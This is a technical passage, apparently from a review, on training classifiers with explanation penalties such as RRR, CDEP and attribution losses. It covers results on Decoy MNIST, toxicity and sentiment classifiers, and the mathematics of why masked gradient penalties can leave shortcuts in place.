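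Rao and colleagues avoided this advantage on Waterbirds-100. The published validation set contains all four combinations of bird and background, but they removed the two missing from training because using them would leak information about the test set. They then used accuracy on the remaining images to decide when to stop training. Their modest gains are closer to what a developer without unbiased data could expect, and should not be compared directly with the near-complete recoveries on Decoy MNIST.

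### Other reasons the rankings disagree

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most effort on it, which may favor it in comparisons. CDEP and the activation penalty each ranked first in the paper that introduced it. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) likewise reports that its method beat the input-gradient penalty on all three of its datasets with spurious features. Friedrich and colleagues' study is more reassuring because the researchers had helped develop the Grad-CAM penalty, RBR and counterexamples, yet RRR, from another group, did at least as well as any of these on the clothing pictures.

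The shortcut's position also matters. In Decoy MNIST, a network can avoid the decoy by ignoring all four corners. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) made this impossible by placing the decoy and the digit side by side and swapping their positions at random, so the network had to tell them apart wherever they appeared. The input-gradient penalty still beat ordinary training, but it also weakened the network's response to the digit, and combining it with robust training worked far better. The paper gives the new layout as the likely reason its results differ from Rieger and colleagues'.

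Even with the standard layout, networks differ in how much they rely on the square. Without a penalty, Rieger and colleagues' network scored 60.1% on Decoy MNIST and Friedrich and colleagues' scored 78.9%, although both had two convolutional layers of the same size. A final accuracy of 97% is therefore a gain of about 37 points in the first study and 18 in the second.

Which penalty does best can also depend on the measure. On ISIC, the Grad-CAM penalty left accuracy unchanged at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the patch the explanations highlighted, and for Grad-CAM maps this fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. The penalty looks almost perfect by this second measure despite not improving accuracy, but the second measure tracks the same quantity that training had reduced.

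For a small convolutional network and a shortcut with clear edges, RRR is the best-supported choice. It recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in each study that tested it on Decoy MNIST, and Friedrich and colleagues found that its accuracy changed least as they varied the penalty weight. RBR, HINT and CDEP needed careful calibration to keep training from collapsing. A developer who has no unbiased data for choosing the weight may benefit more from RRR's stability than from one or two extra points of accuracy at the ideal setting. For deeper convolutional networks, the activation penalty has performed better against text tags, but so far only in tests by its inventors.

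## Does the method help text classifiers?

Explanation penalties have helped text classifiers most clearly when developers could list misleading words in advance, such as group names that often appear in abusive comments. Training with words that annotators marked as relevant has rarely raised accuracy on ordinary test data, though it has sometimes helped on text from other sources. Most of this evidence comes from methods related to RRR rather than RRR itself, partly because the plain input gradient is awkward to use with words.

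### From pixels to words

Nobody can differentiate a model's output with respect to a word, because there is no such thing as a slightly different word. A neural text classifier first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of perhaps a hundred learned numbers, and the gradient is taken with respect to those numbers. A mask marks whole words, so the developer has to reduce the list of derivatives for each word to one score. A common choice is to multiply each derivative by the embedding entry it belongs to and add up the products:

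$$a_t = \sum_j e_{tj}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{tj}},$$

where $e_{tj}$ is entry $j$ of the embedding of word $t$. If the model were linear, this would be exactly the change in output from replacing the word's embedding with zeros.

Summing over a word's embedding entries can hide sensitivity. If the embedding is $(2, 1)$ and the gradient is $(1, -2)$, the score is $2 - 2 = 0$, although the output responds to both entries. Penalizing the square of every derivative, as RRR does with pixels, would avoid this cancellation. But with text, training usually adjusts the embeddings too, so it can shrink RRR's penalty without changing any predictions. If all the embeddings become ten times larger and the weights applied to them ten times smaller, every squared derivative falls by a factor of 100. The summed score stays the same, because the larger embedding offsets the smaller derivative.

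Some masks are also very easy to make for text. A program can find every occurrence of a listed word, whereas a person or a detector has to locate a coloured patch in each photograph. The same program could delete the word as easily, so a penalty on listed words is worth using only if it works better than deletion.

### Annotator rationales

People were marking evidence in text for classifiers ten years before RRR. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with film reviews labeled positive or negative. One of them read 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade a reader to see the film or avoid it, about eight or nine per review. A *rationale* is a passage marked as evidence for a label, whereas an RRR mask marks what is irrelevant.

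Their classifier was a support vector machine, a linear model that gives each word in the vocabulary a weight. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the model to be less sure about the copy:

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $x_i$ records which words occur in review $i$, $v_{ij}$ is the same record after deleting phrase $j$, $y_i$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and $\mu$ is a margin. Training penalized violations of the constraint but allowed them. Suppose the deleted phrase is "the romance was enchanting" and the words "the" and "was" occur elsewhere in the review. Only "romance" and "enchanting" disappear from the record, so the constraint favors a higher combined weight on those two words.

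With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised test accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Training on the highlighted phrases alone gave worse results than ordinary training, and even than training on the reviews with those phrases cut out. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) followed this with a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight, in *Modeling Annotators*.

Neural networks have gained less than linear models. According to Rieger and colleagues, a 2019 extension of the idea to convolutional networks improved the explanations but not the accuracy. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, list later attempts that regularized gradients or attention weights, or trained a separate network to select the evidence, and conclude that these have generally failed to improve accuracy significantly. One likely reason is that a linear model trained from scratch on 1,600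 reviews has to learn from them that "enchanting" is praise, while a network pretrained on a large amount of text has probably learned this already.

### Group names in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments, often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, because words such as "gay" appear disproportionately in the abusive part of the training data. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085.

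Their remedy was to list the identity terms and push the attribution of each one towards zero. They used integrated gradients, summed over the embedding to give one attribution $a_i$ per word, and trained with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2,$$

where $t_i$ is the target for word $i$. The target is 0 for an identity term. For every other word they set the target equal to the attribution itself, so that word adds nothing. After training with this loss, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

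Liu and Avci compared the penalty with giving more weight to training comments that contain identity terms, and with replacing every identity term with one shared placeholder. They tested all the models on real comments and on template sentences such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …", with each identity term inserted in turn. The false-positive gap in the table is the sum, over all the terms, of the absolute difference between the false-positive rate for sentences with that term and the overall rate.

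| Training | F1, real comments | AUC, template sentences | False-positive gap, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Identity terms replaced by a placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The placeholder's gap is zero by construction, since the model can't distinguish the terms, but it makes performance on real comments much worse. The penalty nearly closes the gap without this loss in performance. Liu and Avci chose $\lambda$ by the F1 score on ordinary validation comments, so, unlike many of the image results, this one doesn't depend on having unbiased data for tuning.

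The benefit on real comments that mention a group was much smaller. False positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments, and false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. The template sentences are short and artificial, and they probably exaggerate the improvement a website's users would notice. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier gives less weight to an identity term even when somebody uses the term as an insult.

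The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30 minutes with 50 gradient computations per attribution, or to six minutes with 10. Developers can also apply the penalty to a trained model. After two more passes through the data, the false-positive gap was 0.00 and the F1 score on real comments was 0.720, slightly below that of ordinary training.

In a second experiment, Liu and Avci set the target to 1 for a list of swear words and other toxic terms, to train the network to look for them. This helped a great deal when the network had only 1% or 5% of the training comments, but the advantage shrank as the data grew, because a network trained the ordinary way learned to use the same words. With little data, a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word did better than either network.

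### Penalizing a word but not its combinations

Hateful sentences often combine the name of a group with a hostile claim, and a classifier should be able to use that combination. Integrated gradients don't distinguish this well from treating the name alone as evidence of hate. For example, a toy model that outputs $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the name is present and $x_2$ is 1 if a hostile word is present, never flags the name alone. Yet when both words are present, integrated gradients (with zeros as the reference) give each of them an attribution of 0.5, so Liu and Avci's loss would penalize the model even though it uses the name only in combination with a hostile word.

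Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used an attribution that averages over contexts. For a word $w$ in a sentence $x$, a language model generates alternative versions of the words around it. The method then measures how much the classifier's score for "hate", $s$, changes when padding replaces $w$:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(x) - s(x\setminus w)\,].$$

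The penalty is $\alpha\sum\phi(w)^2$ over the listed group names in the sentence. If the hostile word appears in a tenth of the sampled contexts, the name in the toy model gets an attribution of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which makes the penalty 25 times smaller. The attribution is a difference between two outputs, so it is closer to measuring reliance than a gradient is, and training needs only ordinary backpropagation.

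Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. They listed 25 group names. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain these names and assumed that none were hate speech. A model that never flags anything would score 100% on the articles, so the score is only meaningful together with performance on Gab. These are averages over ten runs:

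| Training | F1, Gab | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Penalty without sampled contexts, $\alpha=0.1$ | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| Penalty with sampled contexts, $\alpha=0.1$ | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Penalty with sampled contexts, $\alpha=1$ | 66.7% | 90.1% |

The stronger context-based penalty cut false alarms from 22% to 10% of the articles. Deleting the names did as well on the articles but lowered F1 on Gab by over four points, mainly because the classifier missed hateful posts. The penalty without sampled contexts did little better than deletion, as the toy model would suggest. The ordinary model's F1 varied by about three points between runs, so the apparent gain from 67.9% to 69.5% may be noise.

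There was less room for improvement with data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, because ordinary BERT already scored 92.3% on the news articles. The score was 92.5% with deletion and 95.4% with the stronger penalty. F1 scores were between 54% and 56% for all three.

### Planted words in film reviews

Nobody knows exactly how much a natural shortcut contributes to a model's predictions. Rieger and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, and used CDEP to remove them. They made three versions of the training set:

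- They inserted "text" at a random place in each positive sentence and "video" in each negative one.
- They used "the" only in sentences of one class and "a" only in sentences of the other.
- They made "she" a sign of a positive review and "he" a sign of a negative one. Only about 2% of the training sentences contain these pronouns, so they measured accuracy on the test sentences that do.

The test sentences did not have the planted pattern. CDEP raised the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, from 56.6% to 75.4% for the random words, from 57.8% to 68.2% for the articles and from 64.2% to 78.0% for the pronouns. Without a penalty, the networks for the random words and the articles were not much better than guessing, which would give about 50%.

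The pronoun result is the most realistic. A shortcut in 2% of the training data barely affects overall accuracy, so ordinary testing would probably miss it, yet this one misled the network on many of the sentences where it appeared. The article shortcut was the hardest of the three to correct. Rieger and colleagues report no accuracy for a network trained without planted words, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy CDEP restored. They also did not compare CDEP with RRR or with deleting the planted words. Deleting "text" and "video" would have fully solved the first version, and a review without articles or pronouns is still easy to classify.

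### Rationales and unfamiliar text

Developers who don't know which words are misleading can still ask annotators to mark the relevant ones and hope that the model generalizes better. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied this with BigBird, a transformer that can read long documents. They trained it on SST sentences and tested it on reviews of products (Amazon), businesses (Yelp) and films. The film reviews were much longer than the training sentences.

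They compared three kinds of explanation: the gradient multiplied by the embedding, the attention weights in the last layer (which control how much each word contributes to the representation of the others), and the output of an extra network trained to produce rationales. For each, they tried six losses that compare the model's score for each word with the annotator's mark, which is 1 for relevant words and 0 for all others. The table shows accuracy for four of the 18 combinations, averaged over three runs.

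| Explanation | Loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Gradient × embedding | Absolute difference | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Attention | Absolute difference | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Gradient × embedding | Ranking | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Separate network | Cross-entropy | 94.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 74.7% |

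All of these models are about equally accurate on SST, but their accuracy on the long film reviews ranges from 74.7% to 96.2%. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and training with rationales can raise or lower accuracy on the long reviews. Joshi and colleagues think the ranking loss may be too weak a signal, because it only requires relevant words to score higher than irrelevant ones. They suspect that the separate network did badly because they had not trained it to be faithful to the classifier.

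A developer with only SST data would find it hard to tell the good combinations from the bad ones. Joshi and colleagues picked the second row for their later experiments by its validation accuracy on SST, and it turned out to be one of the better choices. With differences this small, that may have been luck. The baseline's accuracy also varied over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on the long reviews and 1.4 points on Amazon, each slightly more than the second row's gain.

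Joshi and colleagues ran the same comparison on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. After ordinary training on a dataset called e-SNLI, BigBird had an F1 of 46.2% on a second dataset, MNLI, while most of the gradient-based versions reached 52% to 55%. Joshi and colleagues report no significant gains on the training datasets, although most gradient-based versions scored about 79% on e-SNLI, compared with 76% for ordinary training.

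Another test used contrast sets, which pair a test example with slightly edited versions that may have a different answer. A model gets credit only if it classifies the original and all its edits correctly. On film reviews, the gradient and absolute-difference combination raised this score from 73.9% to 81.5%. On natural language inference, the gradient-based versions stayed within about two points of the baseline's 16.8%, so their better F1 on MNLI did not come with more consistent answers when the wording changed slightly.

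On unfamiliar reviews, general lists of emotional words worked about as well as the annotators' marks, and sometimes better. Joshi and colleagues suggest that such a list is less tied to the wording of one dataset. The lists did worse on synthetic sentences designed to test particular skills, such as handling negation. Only one of the six models trained with the lists beat ordinary training on these sentences.

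### When a rationale tells the model something new

Carton and colleagues tested whether rationales contain information that a model can use. They gave BERT only the passages that annotators had marked and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on the full text. The three datasets were MultiRC (questions about a passage), FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) and E-SNLI (the same inference data that Joshi and colleagues used). They then trained one network to select a rationale and another to classify the text from it, and taught the first to match the annotators' choices.

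| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, annotators' rationale only | Pair of networks, standard training | Pair of networks, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

On MultiRC, the rationales helped BERT by removing distracting text, and training on rationales eventually helped most on this dataset. Standard rationale training still did worse than plain BERT, because it counted every word equally and the selected rationales were not accurate enough. When Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the annotators' MultiRC rationales, the advantage over the full text disappeared after they had removed about 40% of the words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

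The best variants for MultiRC and E-SNLI therefore put more weight on finding all the relevant words. On all three datasets, the best variant also tagged words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. Training only on the rationales that led BERT to the right answer did not help. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because each is the best result from many variants (72 for MultiRC and FEVER, 36 for E-SNLI). The gain over plain BERT on E-SNLI was not statistically significant.

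These results are a reason not to turn rationales into RRR masks by marking everything the annotator left out as irrelevant. In one FEVER example, the claim to be refuted is that a film company is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator's rationale omits the sentence stating that the company belongs to a Chinese conglomerate, so such a mask would penalize the model for using the decisive evidence. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to mark everything, and the most thorough annotator marked more than twice as many phrases per review as the least thorough. Their loss tolerates incomplete and uneven marking because it places no constraint on unmarked words.

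Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, ask more generally what explanations can add to training. They distinguish using an explanation as a model's input, as an additional target for it to predict, and as a prior, meaning information about which weights are likely to be good. They count RRR as a prior. If training looks for the weights that maximize

$$p(Y\mid X,\theta)\;p(\theta),$$

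then taking the negative logarithm turns the first factor into the cross-entropy and the second into a penalty. RRR's gradient term corresponds to $p(\theta) \propto \exp(-\lambda_1\sum A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2)$, which gives low probability to weights that make the model sensitive to marked features.

Hase and Bansal considered input the most promising of the three roles for explanations, and built a system that retrieves explanations of earlier examples when it classifies a new one. On an artificial task designed so that explanations supply missing information, the system was more than 95% accurate, compared with less than 65% for models without explanations. On three existing datasets, including e-SNLI, retrieval did not help. They suggest that for some tasks, human explanations may add nothing to what a pretrained model has already learned or can infer from the input.

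This would explain why marking the relevant words so often fails to raise accuracy, and why Liu and Avci's list of toxic words stopped mattering once the network had enough data. The objection is weaker against penalties on known shortcuts. BERT had already been pretrained on a large amount of text when Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned it, but it still learned from the Gab posts to treat the names of groups as signs of hate. Larger language models may need even less help finding the relevant words, but they can still learn from a skewed training set that a harmless word predicts the label, and a list of such words gives them information that the training labels do not contain.

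## How can a model's gradients ignore a region that the model still uses?

RRR penalizes the gradient only at the training examples, so a model's gradient with respect to the marked feature can be zero at every example while its predictions still depend on that feature. The model can also stop using the marked feature and learn the same shortcut from unmarked ones.

### Flat at every training example

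Suppose a shortcut $s$ takes only the values −1 and +1 in the training data, like a hospital tag that is either absent or present. The model's output depends on it through

$$g(s) = \frac{3s - s^3}{2}, \qquad g'(s) = \frac{3}{2}\,(1 - s^2).$$

| $s$ | Output $g(s)$ | Derivative $g'(s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.986 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 1.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The shortcut alone determines the output, which is −1 at one training value and +1 at the other. But the derivative of the output with respect to the shortcut is zero at both values, so a penalty on it there is also zero. Nearby, at $s = 0.9$, the derivative is already 0.285.

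The full RRR loss can also fail to penalize this reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a logistic classifier has the score $4g(s)$, and $s$ is 1 for every training example in class 1 and −1 for every example in class 0. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.982 on every example, for a cross-entropy of 0.018. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)\,4g'(s)$, which is zero because $g'(s)=0$ at both values of $s$. Apart from weight decay, a model that reached the same probabilities using the intended evidence would have the same loss. But if we set the shortcut $s$ to a neutral value of 0, the first classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 on every example.

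The difference between the two outputs is the integral of the derivative over the interval between them:

$$g(1) - g(-1) = \int_{-1}^{1} g'(s)\,ds = 2.$$

The derivative must therefore average 1 over the interval, but it can be zero at both ends, which are the only points where RRR constrains it.

Ghitu and colleagues describe the gap with a second-order Taylor expansion. For a change $\delta$ that affects only marked features,

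$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $x$. A zero gradient removes the middle term, but the last one remains. In the cubic example the second derivative at $s=1$ is −3, so moving to 0.9 should change the output by about −0.015, and the actual change is −0.0145.

### Why smoothness matters

A function that starts flat, rises and becomes flat again has to bend, so a limit on bending also limits how much it can rise. Suppose the second derivative is never larger than $M$ in size, and the slope is zero at two training values a distance $d$ apart. At a distance $t$ from the nearer end, the slope is then at most $Mt$. The outputs at the two values can differ by at most

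$$2\int_0^{d/2} M t\,dt = \frac{M d^2}{4}.$$

In the cubic example, $d$ is 2, so the limit equals $M$. The cubic's second derivative reaches 3 in size, so the limit is 3, and the outputs differ by 2. If training kept the second derivative below 0.1 in size, the shortcut could change the output by at most 0.1.

Because the limit depends on the square of the distance, a shortcut with closely spaced values is harder to hide in this way. This may partly explain why RRR did so well on Decoy MNIST, where neighbouring brightness levels of the grey square are only about a tenth of the full range apart. To raise its output by a given amount between two neighbouring levels, a smooth model would need about a hundred times as much curvature as between black and white. A tag that is either present or absent has a much wider gap between its two values. However, each training image shows the square at only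 one brightness, so the close spacing helps only if the network responds to the square in much the same way across images.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues proved a related result in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, using Gaussian process regression, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the data. Their inputs have two features, $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. Besides fitting the usual training values, they required $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 0$ at every training point, as a perfectly successful gradient penalty would ensure.

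How quickly the functions vary depends on a length scale $\theta_i$ for each feature, and a long length scale means a smooth function. Heo and colleagues gave $1/\theta_i^2$ a Gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose average is $\alpha/\beta$. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how much the prediction changes when the shortcut moves by $\delta$:

$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\;\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right),$$

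where $\Theta$ means "of this order", leaving out constant factors. In words, the prediction can still vary with the shortcut even though its gradient is zero at all the data, and the variation is proportional to $\alpha/\beta$. Making it small requires a small $\alpha/\beta$, and therefore very smooth functions.

The theorem describes how the variation scales, but it doesn't guarantee that every model uses the shortcut. If all the training labels were zero, for example, the fitted function would be zero everywhere, so the constants that $\Theta$ leaves out must depend on the labels. The proof also assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance, along the shortcut, from $x$ to any training point, so it applies to the gaps between training points and the region beyond them.

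In principle, a longer length scale for the shortcut would solve the problem by smoothing only the model's response to that feature. Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks don't have a separate length scale for each feature. Developers can only smooth the whole network, for example with weight decay, which also weakens its response to the features it should use.

Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-layer network trained on points in a plane. The horizontal position is the relevant feature and the vertical position is the shortcut, so a network that ignores the shortcut should have a vertical decision boundary. With the input-gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at all the training points but curved overall, so moving a point straight up or down could still change its class. The boundary straightened when they set the weight decay to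 1.

Ross and colleagues succeeded on Decoy MNIST with a very small weight-decay value, which suggests that heavy smoothing is not always necessary, although weight-decay values are not directly comparable between datasets.

### Exact cancellation in ReLU networks

A ReLU network can be completely flat around each training point. For example,

$$h(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1) - 1$$

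is −1 at $s=-1$ and 1 at $s=1$. At $s=1$ both units are on, and their slopes of 2 and −2 cancel. At $s=-1$ both are off. Between −0.5 and 0.5 only the first is on, so the slope is 2. The derivative at 0.9 is still exactly zero, so unlike with the cubic, a small step away from the data reveals nothing.

Heo and colleagues analysed this mechanism for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A zero gradient at a training point means that the contributions of the active units cancel there. When the shortcut changes, some units switch on or off, and the contributions may no longer cancel. The output can then change by up to an amount proportional to the size of the shortcut's change and the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces. This is an upper limit, so a network with large weights may still ignore the shortcut.

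### How training can lead to saturation

The saturated functions described earlier are flat at an input because the feature has already had its effect there. A gradient penalty can actively push a model into this state. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\tanh(ws)$, which levels off at −1 and 1, and $s$ is again −1 or +1. At both values, the slope of the unit's output with respect to $s$ is

$$\frac{w}{\cosh^2 w}.$$

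The slope is 0.42 for $w=1$, 0.14 for $w=2$ and 0.0009 for $w=5$. It also approaches zero as $w$ approaches zero, and it is largest when $w$ is about 0.77. If $w$ starts below 0.77, gradient descent on the squared slope lowers it, and the unit gradually stops using the shortcut. If $w$ starts above 0.77, gradient descent raises it. The penalty still falls, but the unit becomes an almost perfect switch controlled by the shortcut.

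In a real network, the cross-entropy also affects $w$ and tends to increase it if the shortcut predicts the label. RRR's factor of $(1-2p)$ would also move the turning point. But the example suggests that a penalty is more likely to remove a shortcut if it acts from the start of training, while the weights are small and the network is nearly linear. Once the network has learned to use the shortcut as a switch, its gradient with respect to the shortcut is already small, so the penalty has little effect.

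Saturation can also occur at the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that when a model is very confident in the correct class, its loss and the loss gradient are both close to zero, so noise from training can easily dominate the gradient. RRR avoids much of this problem by using log-probabilities, but these do not help with a saturated hidden unit, because the flat section lies between the input and all the class scores.

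### The same shortcut outside the mask

A model may also have a small gradient on the marked region because it really has stopped using that region, having found the shortcut somewhere else. Suppose an annotator marks pixel $s$ on a hospital tag but misses pixel $u$ at the tag's edge, and the two pixels are equal in every image. Two models could be

$$f_A = 3s \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_B = 3u.$$

RRR penalizes $f_A$ but not $f_B$, although they give the same output for every image that occurs. Changing $s$ alone would not change $f_B$'s output, so the gradient here is correct at the marked pixel. A different attribution method would not help, because the mask is incomplete.

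Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and this part is called the data manifold. In the example, it lies on the line $s=u$. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes a similar point about the penalty, described earlier, that pushes models' input gradients towards right angles. Models can satisfy this penalty and still give identical predictions on every natural input, because their gradients differ only in directions in which natural inputs do not vary. The gradients of $f_A$ and $f_B$ are also at right angles, yet moving along the line $s=u$ changes both outputs equally. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* therefore suggests comparing gradients only along the directions in which the data vary.

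This can happen without unusual curvature, since both models are linear. Shortcuts also often extend beyond any practical mask, as the hospital traces in the chest X-rays did.

An accurate mask can even make matters worse if the shortcut and the relevant evidence are mixed together. Let $z$ be the brightness of an object, which is relevant, and let $s$ be the lighting, which is a shortcut. A pixel on the object records their sum, while a pixel in the background records only the lighting:

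$$x_1 = z + s, \qquad x_2 = s.$$

The model can recover $z$ by subtracting the second pixel, $x_2$, from the first, $x_1$. If an annotator marks the background as irrelevant, the penalty pushes the weight on $x_2$ towards zero. The model is then left with $x_1$, which varies with the lighting. The penalty applies to the correct model, $x_1 - x_2$, because that model uses the background to remove the shortcut's effect.

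*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) identifies a related problem with the right-angle penalty. When the inputs mix underlying factors, two classifiers that each correctly use a different factor generally do not have gradients at right angles, so the penalty no longer guarantees that training produces the intended classifier.

In the benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues, the colour casts are mixed with the relevant evidence. If the mask covers only the background, the model can still use the same cast on the object, where the penalty does not apply.

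### Shifting every class score equally

Some explanation penalties use the gradient of a logit, which is a class score before the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a logit's gradient can change arbitrarily without any change in the model's predictions. If $z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, and we add the same function $q(x)$ to every logit, then

$$\frac{e^{z_i+q}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+q}} = \frac{e^q\,e^{z_i}}{e^q\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

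The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla q(x)$.

For example, suppose the logits are $3s$ for class 1 and $-3s$ for class 0, with $s=1$ in class 1 and $s=-1$ in class 0 as before. The gradient of the correct class's logit is 3 or −3. Adding $q(s) = -\tfrac{3}{2}s^2$ to both logits gives

$$\tilde z_1 = 3s - \tfrac{3}{2}s^2, \qquad \tilde z_0 = -3s - \tfrac{3}{2}s^2.$$

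Now the correct class's logit has zero gradient at both training values. The difference between the logits is still $6s$, so the model relies on the shortcut as much as before. In the cubic example, the shortcut had little effect near the training values, but here the difference has the same slope everywhere.

Ordinary training does not determine $q$, because the cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and the same gradients after the softmax but very different gradients before it. Penalizing the gradient of the correct class's logit would push training toward a $q$ that cancels that gradient. The Grad-CAM penalty could in principle have the same problem, because Grad-CAM weights its activation maps by the gradient of a logit.

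RRR avoids this problem because it uses log-probabilities. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

$$\log \hat y_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Adding $q$ to every logit raises both terms by $q$, and the two changes cancel. The same cancellation appears in the gradient,

$$\nabla\log\hat y_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j \hat y_j\,\nabla z_j.$$

Both terms gain $\nabla q$, since the probabilities add up to 1. Penalizing the squared gradient of each class's logit separately would also prevent complete cancellation, because no single $q$ can cancel the gradients of two logits that respond differently to the shortcut.

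With three or more classes, though, RRR's sum over log-probabilities can also hide a shortcut because the gradients for different classes cancel. Suppose a model gives classes a, b and c probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and raising a marked feature by 1 raises b's logit by 3, lowers c's by 3 and leaves a's unchanged. The log-probabilities of a, b and c then have gradients of 0, 3 and −3, so their sum and RRR's penalty are zero. Yet raising the feature by 2 changes the prediction to b, with a probability of about 0.80. The cancellation is exact only when b and c are equally likely, so it should be less common than the other problems. Squaring each class's gradient before adding them would prevent it.

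Using log-probabilities also does not protect against a function that varies rapidly between training points. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny ripple in the loss can change its gradient a great deal. For example, $0.01\sin(300x)$ has a height of only 0.01, but its slope reaches 3. Without some limit on how sharply the model can vary, we can infer very little about its output elsewhere from its gradient at one point.

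### A by-product of training

Every failure described here can arise in ordinary training, though people can also deliberately alter a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on. Gradient descent lowers the loss through whatever nearby changes to the weights are available. Some changes make the model use the shortcut less, while others flatten its response around the training examples or move its dependence to unmarked features. The two main terms of the loss are the same for any of these changes that produce the same predictions and penalized gradients.

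These examples show that the loss permits such solutions, but not that training usually finds them. Gradient penalties can also make gradients more informative. In an experiment on small photographs, Srinivas and Fleuret penalized the whole input gradient, without masks, and the resulting gradients were better at identifying pixels that contributed little to the classification. Unlike that penalty, a masked penalty leaves an unmarked region to which the network can move its sensitivity.

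Weight decay, small initial weights and closely spaced shortcut values all make it harder for a network to keep using a marked feature while its gradient for that feature is zero, but none of them stops it from finding the shortcut outside the mask. To find out what a trained network relies on, a developer has to change the suspected evidence, including any copies outside the mask, and run the network again. Dembinsky and colleagues tested networks on altered images and found that penalties on attributions had improved the explanations more than the networks' behaviour.

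## Does explanation training change what models rely on, or only how their explanations look?

Training on explanations usually changes a model's explanations, but it changes what the model relies on less often and to a lesser degree. Dembinsky and colleagues compared several training losses on three kinds of shortcut. Losses on attributions increased the share of attribution on the relevant object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy when the shortcut was absent by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

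### Why a penalized explanation is weak evidence

Suppose a developer inspects a skin-cancer model's heat maps and finds them clean, with no attribution on the coloured patches. This is weaker evidence that the model ignores the patches if models that use them often produce clean maps too. For example, if 90% of models that ignore the patches and 10% of models that use them have clean maps after ordinary training, a clean map multiplies the odds that the model ignores the patches by nine.

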